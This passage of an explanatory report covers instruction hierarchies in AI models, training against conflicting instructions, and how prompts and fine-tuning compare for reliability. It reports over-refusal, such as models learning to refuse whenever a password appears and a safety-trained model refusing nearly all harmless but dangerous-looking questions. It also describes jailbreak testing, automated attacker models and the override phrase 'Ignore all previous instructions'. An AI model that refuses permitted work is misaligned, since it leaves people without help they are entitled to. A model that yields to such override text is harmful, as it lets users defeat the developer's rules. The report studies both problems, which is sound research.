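At OpenAI, "system" refers to messages from OpenAI, so the shop's system prompt has developer-level authority. Users can override guidelines implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. User-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults should not drift with the mood of a conversation.

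To resolve a conflict, the model should first collect every instruction that might apply, with the level of its source. It then discards an instruction for any of three reasons:

- It conflicts with the wording or the intent of a higher-level instruction.
- A later message at the same level replaces it.
- It looks like a mistake.

The customer's third message can therefore replace their first, but not the shop's rule. Under the chain of command, lower-level text should also not affect how the model interprets higher-level instructions, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal or a logical argument.

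OpenAI's worked examples show how much a developer may restrict. A maths tutor told to give only hints should go on giving hints when the student writes "Ignore all previous instructions". A shop's assistant may steer customers back to the shop's own products when they ask about a competitor's. A recipe assistant should decline a request for sports news, even though its developer only described the job and didn't ban the topic. If a customer tells a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, the assistant should refuse even though the prompt doesn't forbid that price, because the dealer obviously would not want the deal.

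Root rules also limit developers. A library assistant whose developer allows it to print any book in full should still refuse, and offer a summary instead. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also commits to giving users easy access to safety-critical information and to letting no customisation override a principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. It promises never to use system messages in these products to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. It encourages, but does not require, other developers to follow the same principles.

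OpenAI justifies giving developers wide latitude by arguing that overly restrictive products will lose customers in an open market. The argument is weaker when users cannot see the restrictions, since they may blame the model or never notice that anything is missing.

The October 2026 revision left this division of control in place. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the model's work within both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. The revision moved one rule, keeping an action's side effects small, from root level to user level, so an explicit instruction can now override it. It also added that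 a model that may not do something itself should not get around the ban by delegating the task.

### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic sets out its approach in a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude is the constitution's primary audience, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users are Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions it should give weight to. Anthropic may also issue narrower guidelines on topics such as medical advice or cybersecurity. These take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

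Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator roughly as an employee would treat a fairly trusted employer, and a user as a fairly trusted member of the public. Claude should follow a restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator gives none. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Claude should readily follow the ban on promising refunds, because a shop has an obvious reason for it and customers lose little.

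Operators can narrow Claude's tasks, change its defaults, give it a persona and decide how much users may adjust, but they cannot turn Claude against its users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These protections apply in every operator's product, whereas OpenAI makes the commitments described above only for its own products.

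### Training a model to rank its instructions

A published ranking of instructions has no effect on a model until the model is trained to follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, because training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right replies for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. To measure the gap, OpenAI has GPT-5 Thinking grade replies, with the Spec in the grader's instructions. People first checked the scoring guides by labelling sample replies as compliant or not.

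In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a hierarchy that ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples. The model learned to follow both instructions when a lower-level one was compatible with a higher-level one. In many of the conflicts, it learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. This is close to the reverse of context distillation, because the model learns to disregard text that is in its context.

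OpenAI later added the developer level between system and user, and Guo and colleagues built their IH-Challenge dataset for all four levels. They wanted to avoid three problems. A model may fail a test because the task is hard, which teaches it nothing about priority. A language model that grades subtle conflicts can make mistakes, and reinforcement learning will exploit them. And a model may find a shortcut that scores well without ranking anything. The tasks are therefore simple, a short Python program grades each one, and they come in four families:

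| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| One rule | Include the word "kiwi", or write only valid JSON (a data format) |
| Several rules | Two to six such rules at once |
| Rules that depend on the input | Find the latest city name in a message and return it in one exact format |
| Anti-refusal | State a password that the prompt describes as not confidential |

Training works as follows:

1. A language model writes a high-priority instruction, a grading program, and sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers keep the task if the program sorts the samples correctly, and then check it by hand.
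2. An attacker model writes a low-priority message that conflicts with the instruction. It can try out drafts on the current version of the model in training and revise them, up to a fixed limit.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the finished conflict, with the program's verdict on each reply as the score.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker tests its drafts against the improved version. The grader stays valid because the correct outcome depends only on the high-priority instruction. However, the method works only for rules that a program can check. A program could not check the shop's rule about promises, because promises have no fixed wording, so the shop would have to hope that what the model learned from the kiwi and JSON examples carries over.

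It did to a considerable degree. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini and tested it on 16 benchmarks, some with attacks and tasks unlike those in training. Robustness here means the share of conflicts in which the reply satisfies the highest-priority instruction.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conversations with system–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
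| Conversations with developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations with system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe replies, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Maths competition problems (AIME 2024) | 93% | 94% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The conversations in the second to fourth rows came from people who tried to break earlier OpenAI models. The training made the model better at resisting users but did not change how well it handled conflicts between OpenAI's messages and a developer's. Guo and colleagues do not explain why. The model's score for users' preferences also fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

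The drop in unsafe replies is the most surprising result, because no task in the dataset was about safety in this sense. Guo and colleagues suggest that a harmful request is a user instruction that conflicts with the safety policy, so a model that gets better at ranking instructions will also get better at refusing harmful requests. In the earlier experiments, safety prompts mostly made models refuse more readily. Here the model stayed about as helpful with the policy in place, so it was probably not just refusing more requests of every kind.

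The results held up only partly against determined people. Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers to break the rules in the system prompt and paid a bounty for success, usually $510 split among those who broke a given rule on a given model. The workers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained model, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against GPT-5-Mini. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply, the success rate fell to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the finished model. The attacker got steadily better at breaking the rules, though the same kind of check slowed its improvement.

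Repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained model, such safeguards added little robustness and reduced ability more, and some lowered both.

### The refusal shortcut

If every training task with a password rewards the model for keeping it secret, the model can get the maximum reward by refusing whenever a password comes up, without checking whether anyone has said it was secret.

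The anti-refusal tasks are meant to make this shortcut fail. They present harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, and a refusal scores zero. Guo and colleagues tested whether these tasks mattered by training more models without some of the task families. The middle column shows the average score on tests where the higher-priority instruction permits what the user wants, so a low score means the model refuses too much.

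| Training tasks | Robustness | Complies when permitted | Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four families | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without anti-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |
| Without anti-refusal and one-rule tasks | 92.4% | 89.9% | 75.1% |

The model in the second row is the most robust of the three but the worst to use. In signal detection terms, if F is the rate at which a model wrongly holds back when the request is permitted, the second model has a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of −0.4, compared with about 3.2 and 0.0 for the model trained on everything. The anti-refusal tasks made the model better at telling a conflict from a harmless request and less inclined to hold back. These estimates are rough because they pool different benchmarks and because the correct reply in a conflict is often something other than a refusal.

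Removing the one-rule tasks as well brought most of the helpfulness back (third row), which suggests that they are the main source of the shortcut. Several of these tasks ask the model to keep a secret or avoid certain words, and a refusal usually does both. But it fails a task that requires a city name in an exact format.

The training may not reduce excessive refusal much on tasks unlike those it included. GPT-5-Mini's score on the dataset's own tests for excessive refusal rose from 79% to 100%. Its score on similar tests built from TensorTrust, an online game about guarding passwords, barely changed, going from 91% to 90%.

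### Which side models take

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separate priority from instruction following by design. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, or in the past or the present tense. A program checks which of the two a reply followed. Each pair appeared in four arrangements:

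| Arrangement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One instruction in the system prompt, nothing against it | Whether the model can follow it there |
| One instruction in the user message, no system prompt | Whether the model can follow it there |
| One in the system prompt, the opposite one in the user message | Who wins the conflict |
| Both in the user message | Which one wins without a difference in rank |

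All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When system and user instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases. Inability to follow the instructions cannot explain this range.

The last arrangement is there because a model might prefer whichever instruction comes first, or comes last, regardless of who gave it. The researchers subtract this tendency:

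system authority = rate of following the system prompt in a conflict − rate of following the same instruction when both are in the user message

Suppose, for example, that a model follows the first of two conflicting instructions 40% of the time when both come from the user. If it follows that instruction 85% of the time when it is in the system prompt, the system prompt's authority is 0.45, the difference between the two rates. If the rate instead drops to 10%, the authority is −0.30, which means the model follows the instruction more often when it is in the user message.

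| Model | System authority |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Another Llama model | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues sort the models into three groups. Three models respect the hierarchy, two hardly react to where an instruction is placed, and three give the system prompt less weight than its position alone would suggest. Gemma 3's behaviour is easy to explain, because its chat template has no system role and puts the system text into the user's message, so the model receives no label separating the two. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the system prompt's authority increases with model size.

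Wording affected the groups differently. When user messages used the style of a jailbreak, the two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases, while Gemma 4 31B continued to follow it under every combination of styles. A system prompt with explicit claims of authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points over a plain one, but made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B. Emphatic wording in a system prompt seems to help most with models that have already learned to prioritise system prompts.

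These are open models, the largest with around 31 billion weights, and the conflicts concern format and style. Asking for prose instead of JSON is reasonable, and a model might sensibly agree to it while still following the system prompt's rules on refunds. GPT-5-Mini, by comparison, satisfied the higher-priority instruction in 83% to 86% of the tested conversations before its extra training. Neither study covers the largest models that companies were selling in late 2026, whose makers have had time to train them on these conflicts.

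### A readable signal in a model that sides with the user

Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. To test whether the outcome could be detected inside the model before it replied, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers like those in Usama and Chang's study, on the vectors at the last token before the reply. With equal numbers of both outcomes, the best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy.

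Some conflicts nearly always go the same way, so a fair baseline is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording of the instructions and which one came from the system and which from the user reached 80% accuracy. Using the vectors added 17 points to that baseline. The best probes reached 95% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 20 points above the same kind of baseline, and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, 16 points above it.

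The result shows that the vectors encode which side will win. It does not show that the model represents the system prompt as having authority and then overrules it. To find out whether the signal has any influence on the reply, the researchers added a direction to the vector at one layer while the model was writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector at layer 12, v is the direction that the probes associate with following the system prompt, and α is the strength. The test covered four conflicts and excluded broken replies, such as endless repetitions, which a checking program can wrongly count as compliance. At α = 7, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

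The choice of direction mattered a great deal. The successful direction was the average of four, each from a probe trained on a single conflict. At α = 5, the average produced 39.5% compliance, while the four separate directions produced between 11% and 26%. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes on these conflicts produced only 15.6% compliance, so a direction can predict a model's behaviour very well but do little to change it.

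The experiment ran each conflict both ways round, for eight cases in total. Even with the best direction, only six rose above 65%, and the other two hardly moved. The experiment also covers only one model, with eight billion weights. Still, it suggests that hierarchy training may not have to teach models from scratch which side wins, because the vectors in these three models already carry a signal of it.

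### Strict priority or judgement

A model can apply the ranking strictly, so that the higher instruction always wins, or it can work out what the developer would want in a case that the prompt did not foresee. OpenAI and Anthropic both use some of each approach. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action, with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. He thinks the October revision may have widened the contrast.

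The shop has a practical reason to prefer strict priority, because a customer who argues for an exception to the refund policy stands to gain from it, and the model cannot check the story. OpenAI also argues that a model has access only to the current conversation and rarely has information about the whole situation or the safeguards outside it. A fixed rule also makes answers to similar requests more consistent, so the shop can predict what its assistant will do and a tester can check whether it did so. IH-Challenge depends on such a rule, which lets its programs grade a reply without considering the user's argument.

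OpenAI also has a reason that would still apply if models were much more intelligent. Reasonable people disagree about what is helpful and safe, and greater intelligence would not settle which trade-off to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would set the boundaries itself, and nobody could debate or revise them. A company that trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would be deciding moral questions for all their users.

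One reply is that developers write short prompts and cannot foresee everything. Suppose the shop's prompt limits the assistant to products, orders, deliveries and returns, and a customer asks how to put out burning oil in a pan bought there. Almost any shop owner would want the assistant to answer, even though the question might be off-topic on a strict reading of the prompt. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

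Relying on judgement is also risky, because a model can justify almost anything by privately deciding that somebody would really want it, which replaces that person's judgement with its own. The new Model Spec, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, addresses both this problem and that of following instructions only literally, which fails in cases users did not anticipate. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help people reconsider, without treating its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same approach should apply to instructions from developers.

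Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do when principles conflict. A useful example would set a developer's clear rule against a user's strong interest, with no other principle favouring either side.

Much of the dispute goes away once the two questions in Guo and colleagues' formula are kept apart. The model needs judgement to decide which replies satisfy each source (the sets Cᵢ), and priority matters only when no reply satisfies both. In the burning oil example, the model has to judge what the shop's limit on topics was for, and on a sensible reading there is no conflict. The customer's demand for a refund needs no such judgement, because the rule explicitly covers it. OpenAI's example of the one-dollar car also needs judgement, but there the model has to infer a restriction that the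 dealer never wrote down, and then give it priority.

This also limits what the benchmark results show. In the IH-Challenge tasks and in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' 41 pairs, a program can check whether a reply satisfies an instruction, so the instructions need hardly any interpretation. A model could score 100% on both and still misunderstand the purpose of a shop's rule.

Disagreement remains over developer instructions that are clear and legal but bad for the user. Strict priority favours the developer. Anthropic keeps a short list of user protections that developers can't override, which is also a fixed rule and leaves little to the model's judgement. The shop would lose almost nothing under such a list, because the assistant can refuse to promise the refund and still tell the customer plainly that it can't approve one and who can.

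## How reliably prompts and fine-tuning hold a behaviour

A model can break a rule in its system prompt even when no user argues against it, and a trained habit can disappear when the subject changes. Reliability has four parts, which a developer can measure separately:

| Part | What to measure | Test for the kitchenware shop |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of replies that show the behaviour when they should | How many of 1,000 replies to refund requests avoid a promise? |
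| Persistence | The same share at each turn of a long conversation | Does the assistant still avoid promises after 30 questions about pans? |
| Generality | The same share under new wording and on new topics | Does it also avoid promising a voucher or a free replacement? |
| Side effects | Changes in everything else the model does | Does it answer questions about kettles as well as before? |

### Prompting and training compared directly

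Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, compared the two methods on one target, a conversational tone for a voice assistant. Both work at Restack, a company that sells software for deploying custom models. They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for easier text:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

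Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages and then rewrote the answers conversationally. Marquardt and Brule kept an answer only if it scored at least 75. They trained models on up to 9,000 of these pairs and used 1,000 others for testing. The untrained models received a long prompt asking for a natural tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60, while the trained models received only a short request for a conversational tone. A reply passed if it scored at least 60.

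| Model | Long prompt, no training | Short prompt, 100 examples | Short prompt, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 95.1% (best of 18 settings) | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |

The difference is large, but the design favours training. The formula used to score the replies was also used to select the training answers, so the trained models learned from thousands of examples of what the test rewarded. A prompted model had to aim for a score that it couldn't easily compute while writing. The formula also measures only the length of words and sentences, so a stiff reply in short words and sentences would pass. Marquardt and Brule tried a single long prompt, and it contained no example of a good reply, although Microsoft's guide recommends including one.

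The results with 100 examples also depend heavily on the training settings. The Llama model scored above 90% in only three of the 18 settings, and its scores ranged from 23% to 95%.

On safety, a small informal experiment favoured prompting. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which has had little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, which has had much more. With a suitable safety prompt, the lightly trained model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on harmful requests, and it refused harmless requests two to ten times less often. RealSafe refused nearly every harmless question that looked dangerous. However, the two models were built on different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, so the safety training may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also had only three runs of a few hundred questions each, and it tested only one method of safety training, which seems to have made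 RealSafe too cautious.

Context distillation trains a model to reproduce a prompt's effect, so it allows a closer comparison between training and prompting. Wang, Chen and colleagues' distilled models mostly did slightly worse than the same models with the prompt, so training a behaviour into the weights does not by itself make it more frequent. Training probably outperformed prompting in Marquardt and Brule's test because the examples conveyed the target behaviour better than the prompt did.

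### Twenty rules at once

A system prompt usually contains many rules, and a good reply has to follow all of them. Suppose the shop's prompt has 20 rules and the assistant follows each one in 98% of its replies. If the failures are independent, the share of replies that follow every rule is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a third of the replies break at least one rule. For 98% of replies to be free of mistakes, the assistant would have to follow each rule 99.9% of the time.

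Failures might not be independent. The share of perfect replies could be as high as 98%, if all the failures fell in the same replies, or as low as 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60%, if no two fell in the same reply. These bounds assume that the assistant follows each rule 98% of the time when all 20 are present, which may not be true if the shop tested each rule alone.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models a writing task with one to ten compatible instructions, such as to include a keyword or use bullet points, and checked each one with a program. They predicted how often a reply would follow all ten instructions in two ways. Multiplying the success rates of the instructions when each appeared alone gave predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying the rates measured with the other nine present gave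 predictions that were off by only two. The failures were therefore close to independent, but each instruction failed more often when the others were present.

Adding more instructions reduced compliance with some far more than with others. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a maximum length in 97% of cases when that was the only style rule, but in only 2% when there were five others.

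Even a slight loss per added rule greatly reduces the share of perfect replies. If each additional rule multiplies the rate for every rule by 0.995, the shop's 98% falls to 0.98 × 0.995¹⁹ ≈ 89%, and the share of perfect replies is then 0.89²⁰, or about 10%.

Harada and colleagues used older models, but Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a similar pattern in 15 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each prompt combined up to 12 rules from a pool of 36 types. With k rules in the prompt, the average rate for a single rule was close to

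72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Failures of different rules were mostly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the reply. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on that number.

Vasileva's pooled figures can seem to contradict independence because they combine strong and weak models. With eight rules, models followed each rule about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas independent failures at that average rate would give less than 0.1% (0.41⁸). But if half the models followed each rule 80% of the time and the other half never did, the average would be 40%, and 8.4% of replies would follow all eight rules, even with independent failures in every model. Independence is only a rough description of some models, and Vasileva attributes differences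 between models partly to how strongly their failures cluster.

GPT-5.5 followed every rule in at least half of its replies until the number of rules reached seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Many of these rules are much harder to follow than a shop's. For example, some require the model to hide a message in the text or write a sentence that correctly gives its own word count. Simple prohibitions held up best. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and about 90% of the time across all prompts. This is mildly encouraging for the ban on promising refunds, although a promise is harder to avoid than a single word.

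Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan its reply first did not help. Having it check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle at most two more rules. Taking the best of five raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 points, but the gain should have been more than 50 if the attempts were independent, so a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again.

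### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The best-known test of very long instruction lists is IFScale, introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). A model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500, and models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. A later analysis of the same reports, *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026), gives rates from 7% to 69% at 500 words. Extra reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's rate from 45% to 52%.

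These limits are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models gave roughly the same results, but the newer ones did so well with 500 words that Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000. With the longest lists, some models stopped writing usable reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes broke off and explained that the request was impractical.

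Including a word is an easy instruction because the model can satisfy it once, while a rule about tone or length applies to the whole reply. The earlier result therefore does not show that a prompt can now hold thousands of rules of any kind. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested a mix of rules, including word-count ranges, paragraph counts, forbidden words and exact opening and closing text. With 80 rules or more, none of five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote a single reply that followed them all.

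The two tests also count success differently. Arize reports the share of instructions that the model followed, while Eliav reports the share of replies without any violation. A model that followed each of 80 rules 99% of the time, with independent failures, would write only 45% of its replies without a violation. If it always broke one rule, that share would be zero, so Eliav's result does not mean that the models ignored most of the rules.

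Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message did not reliably help. With 160 rules, it affected four of the five models, improving some and worsening others.

Real prompts also mix kinds of instruction. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions for AI agents that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Kutomanov's literature review, *Instruction Capacity* (2026). *AGENTIF* suggests splitting a long task into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

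### Long conversations

A prompt can also lose influence as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions in as few as eight rounds. They suggested that attention to the system prompt declines as the conversation gets longer.

The formula for attention weights shows how this could happen. The weights have to add up to one, so each new token takes some weight away from the prompt. Suppose a token in the refund rule scores 5 points higher than each of the others in some attention head. Its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), where n is the number of tokens. With 100 tokens the weight is 60%, and with 10,000 it is 1.5%. A model could avoid this decline by learning to give the rule's token a higher score. With a lead of 9.6 points, its weight among 10,000 tokens would be 60%.

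In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured the decline over 50-turn conversations. They took instructions such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and used a language model to judge whether each reply obeyed them. They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

| Instructions | Average drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
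|---|---|---|
| One, in the first message | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, in the first message | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more added later | 63% | 40% |

Part of the drop in the last row comes from the number of instructions, which rises from one at the start to three at the end. The instructions also came from the user's first message, not a system prompt. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers used a sliding window, so some models may have lost the original instruction. Applications normally prevent this by resending the system prompt with every message.

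When a new instruction replaced the old one, even late in the conversation, accuracy returned to its first-turn level. A long conversation therefore does not stop a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn, so something about the accumulated text still hurt accuracy.

This suggests repeating the rule. Kutomanov describes an older test with up to 20 turns in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 points. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed a word limit as conflicting requests about style accumulated. A reminder in the fourth turn brought it back within the limit. GPT-4.1 never exceeded the limit. Anthropic's reminder for long conversations has the same purpose.

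A model can also break a rule that it still remembers. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested after each turn whether models could still recall a constraint, and they almost always could. But when the prompts put pressure on the constraint, Gemini Flash-Lite fell short of it in 42% of runs after one turn and 79% after two. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21%. With neutral prompts, neither model's adherence dropped suddenly. A reminder may therefore work by making the rule more prominent rather than by restoring lost information.

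Fine-tuning seems to have an advantage here, because a trained behaviour does not depend on text that gets further away. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites another 2024 study in which models that lost track of a user's instructions eventually went back to the default behaviour they had learned in training. But a long conversation can influence a trained behaviour too, because the context still affects every token. If the shop trains only on single questions and answers, its examples don't show the model how to behave in the thirtieth turn. Marquardt and Brule tested only single answers, so their 97% doesn't measure whether the behaviour lasts through a conversation.

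### New wording

Small changes in a prompt can strongly affect a model's performance. Eliav cites research from 2024 in which changing only the spacing, separators or capitals in a prompt shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Kutomanov describes a more recent test that presents each task in several close variants, such as a paraphrase or a version with a distraction added. A model gets credit only if it succeeds on all of them. Scores fell by up to 61.8% compared with the ordinary test, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model.

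Part of that drop is probably due to chance. If rephrasing had no effect on a model, and it passed each of four variants 95% of the time with independent failures, it would still pass all four only 81% of the time, a drop of 14%. To isolate the effect of wording, the test would also have to run the same wording several times.

Fine-tuning can make a model less dependent on the exact prompt. *Point of Order* (2025) compares models that simulate particular speakers in civic meetings. Untuned models needed detailed descriptions of the speakers. When the researchers cut these down, speeches could be traced to the right speaker with only 9% accuracy, down from 23%. Fine-tuned models kept the speakers' styles even with a simplified prompt, and extra detail sometimes made them slightly worse. The distilled models that did worse when their old prompt was restored had a more serious form of this problem.

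### New questions about the same information

Fine-tuning a model on information works less well than placing it in the context when the model has to draw conclusions from it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned models, mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash, on invented information or placed it in the context. They then tested the models on questions whose answers followed from the information but did not appear in it in that form.

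In one test, the model learned that a fictional person, Daphne Barrington, directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, and then had to name the director when given the film. With the whole dataset in the context, the model got nearly all such questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing, because it preferred names that had correctly completed other descriptions in training.

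This happens because training on a sentence that starts with the name raises the probability of the description given the name, but no term in the loss trains the model to predict the name given the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use attention to find either half from the other.

Information in the context also led to better results on syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. But the advantage varied:

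- It was smaller for reversed comparisons between invented things, such as which of two is more dangerous.
- In a large, connected set of facts about invented categories, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer.
- Where training gave only one fact about a category, namely which larger category it belonged to, both methods did poorly and the context helped very little.

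The comparison was not perfectly matched for the largest datasets. Lampinen and colleagues put only one in eight of the documents into the context, because the model answered less well when the context was too long. Much of the information appeared in several documents, so leaving out the rest may have mattered little, but the need to do so shows that context has limits too. The made-up words may also have affected the results, and the experiments cover only one model family. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work that finds the two kinds of learning more alike than they seem.

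They also narrowed the gap by having a model read the data in its context before training and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions. They added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, and in many cases better than having the information in the context. The model learned the conclusions more effectively when the training text stated them, even though the original data already implied them.

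These results matter more for facts and rules than for tone. Suppose the shop's policy covers items under 20 euros that arrive broken, and a customer asks about a cracked mug that cost 15 euros. The model has to connect the price and the damage with the policy. If the policy is in the prompt, the model can look up both conditions. If the shop trained the model on the policy's text, the model may be able to recite it and still give the wrong answer. A friendly tone doesn't need this reasoning, because every training reply demonstrates it and the model can reproduce it on any subject. This may be why Marquardt and Brule's training worked so well on questions the models had not seen.

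The shop could avoid much of the problem by training on replies to many different cases instead of on the policy itself. But it would have to think of those cases in advance or have a model generate them.

### What else changes

Both methods can damage abilities the developer wanted to leave alone. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which adding a requirement about the answer's form cut one model's accuracy on school maths problems from 93% to 27%. Other instructions do little harm. In Harada and colleagues' coding test, the share of working programs stayed fairly stable as they added more style rules.

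Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen because the training loss covers only the training examples, which is also why trained behaviour spreads to other prompts. Dong and colleagues point out that training a new persona therefore requires careful balancing.

Developers can easily miss such damage. Marquardt and Brule checked for it by turning each reply and its expected answer into vectors that represent meaning, then measuring how close the two were. The similarity rose after training, from 0.79 to 0.86 in the best Llama settings, and they concluded that quality had not suffered. But the expected answers had the same style and came from the same kind of Wikipedia question as the training data, so the test could not have revealed a loss in arithmetic, coding or following other instructions. A vector comparison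 may also miss a wrong date in an otherwise similar sentence.

Training for one kind of good behaviour can also reduce another. For example, RealSafe refused nearly all harmless questions that looked dangerous, and refusal became a shortcut in Guo and colleagues' training.

How much a model gains or loses depends on the examples and how the trainer presents them. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting documents into separate sentences greatly improved fine-tuning on some datasets, but made ordinary fine-tuning worse on the large set of connected facts. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small add-on to control how strongly a model follows an instruction, got better results from more varied instructions than from longer training.

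The shop could have the same problem with its refund examples. If every customer in the training file asks for a refund directly, the model may learn to react to the word "refund" and miss a customer who writes "So you'll put the 40 euros back on my card?" A test set built the same way would have the same gaps, so the model could score very well on it and still fail with real customers.

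## How developers choose between a prompt and training

When people notice a fault in a model that is already in use, the quickest remedy is usually a prompt fix, an instruction in the system prompt that corrects a trained behaviour without retraining. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins was one. A typical prompt fix goes through four stages:

1. Users or testers notice a fault in a model that has just come out or is about to.
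2. The developer adds an instruction that suppresses it.
3. The model maker removes the cause when it trains a later model.
4. The developer deletes the instruction.

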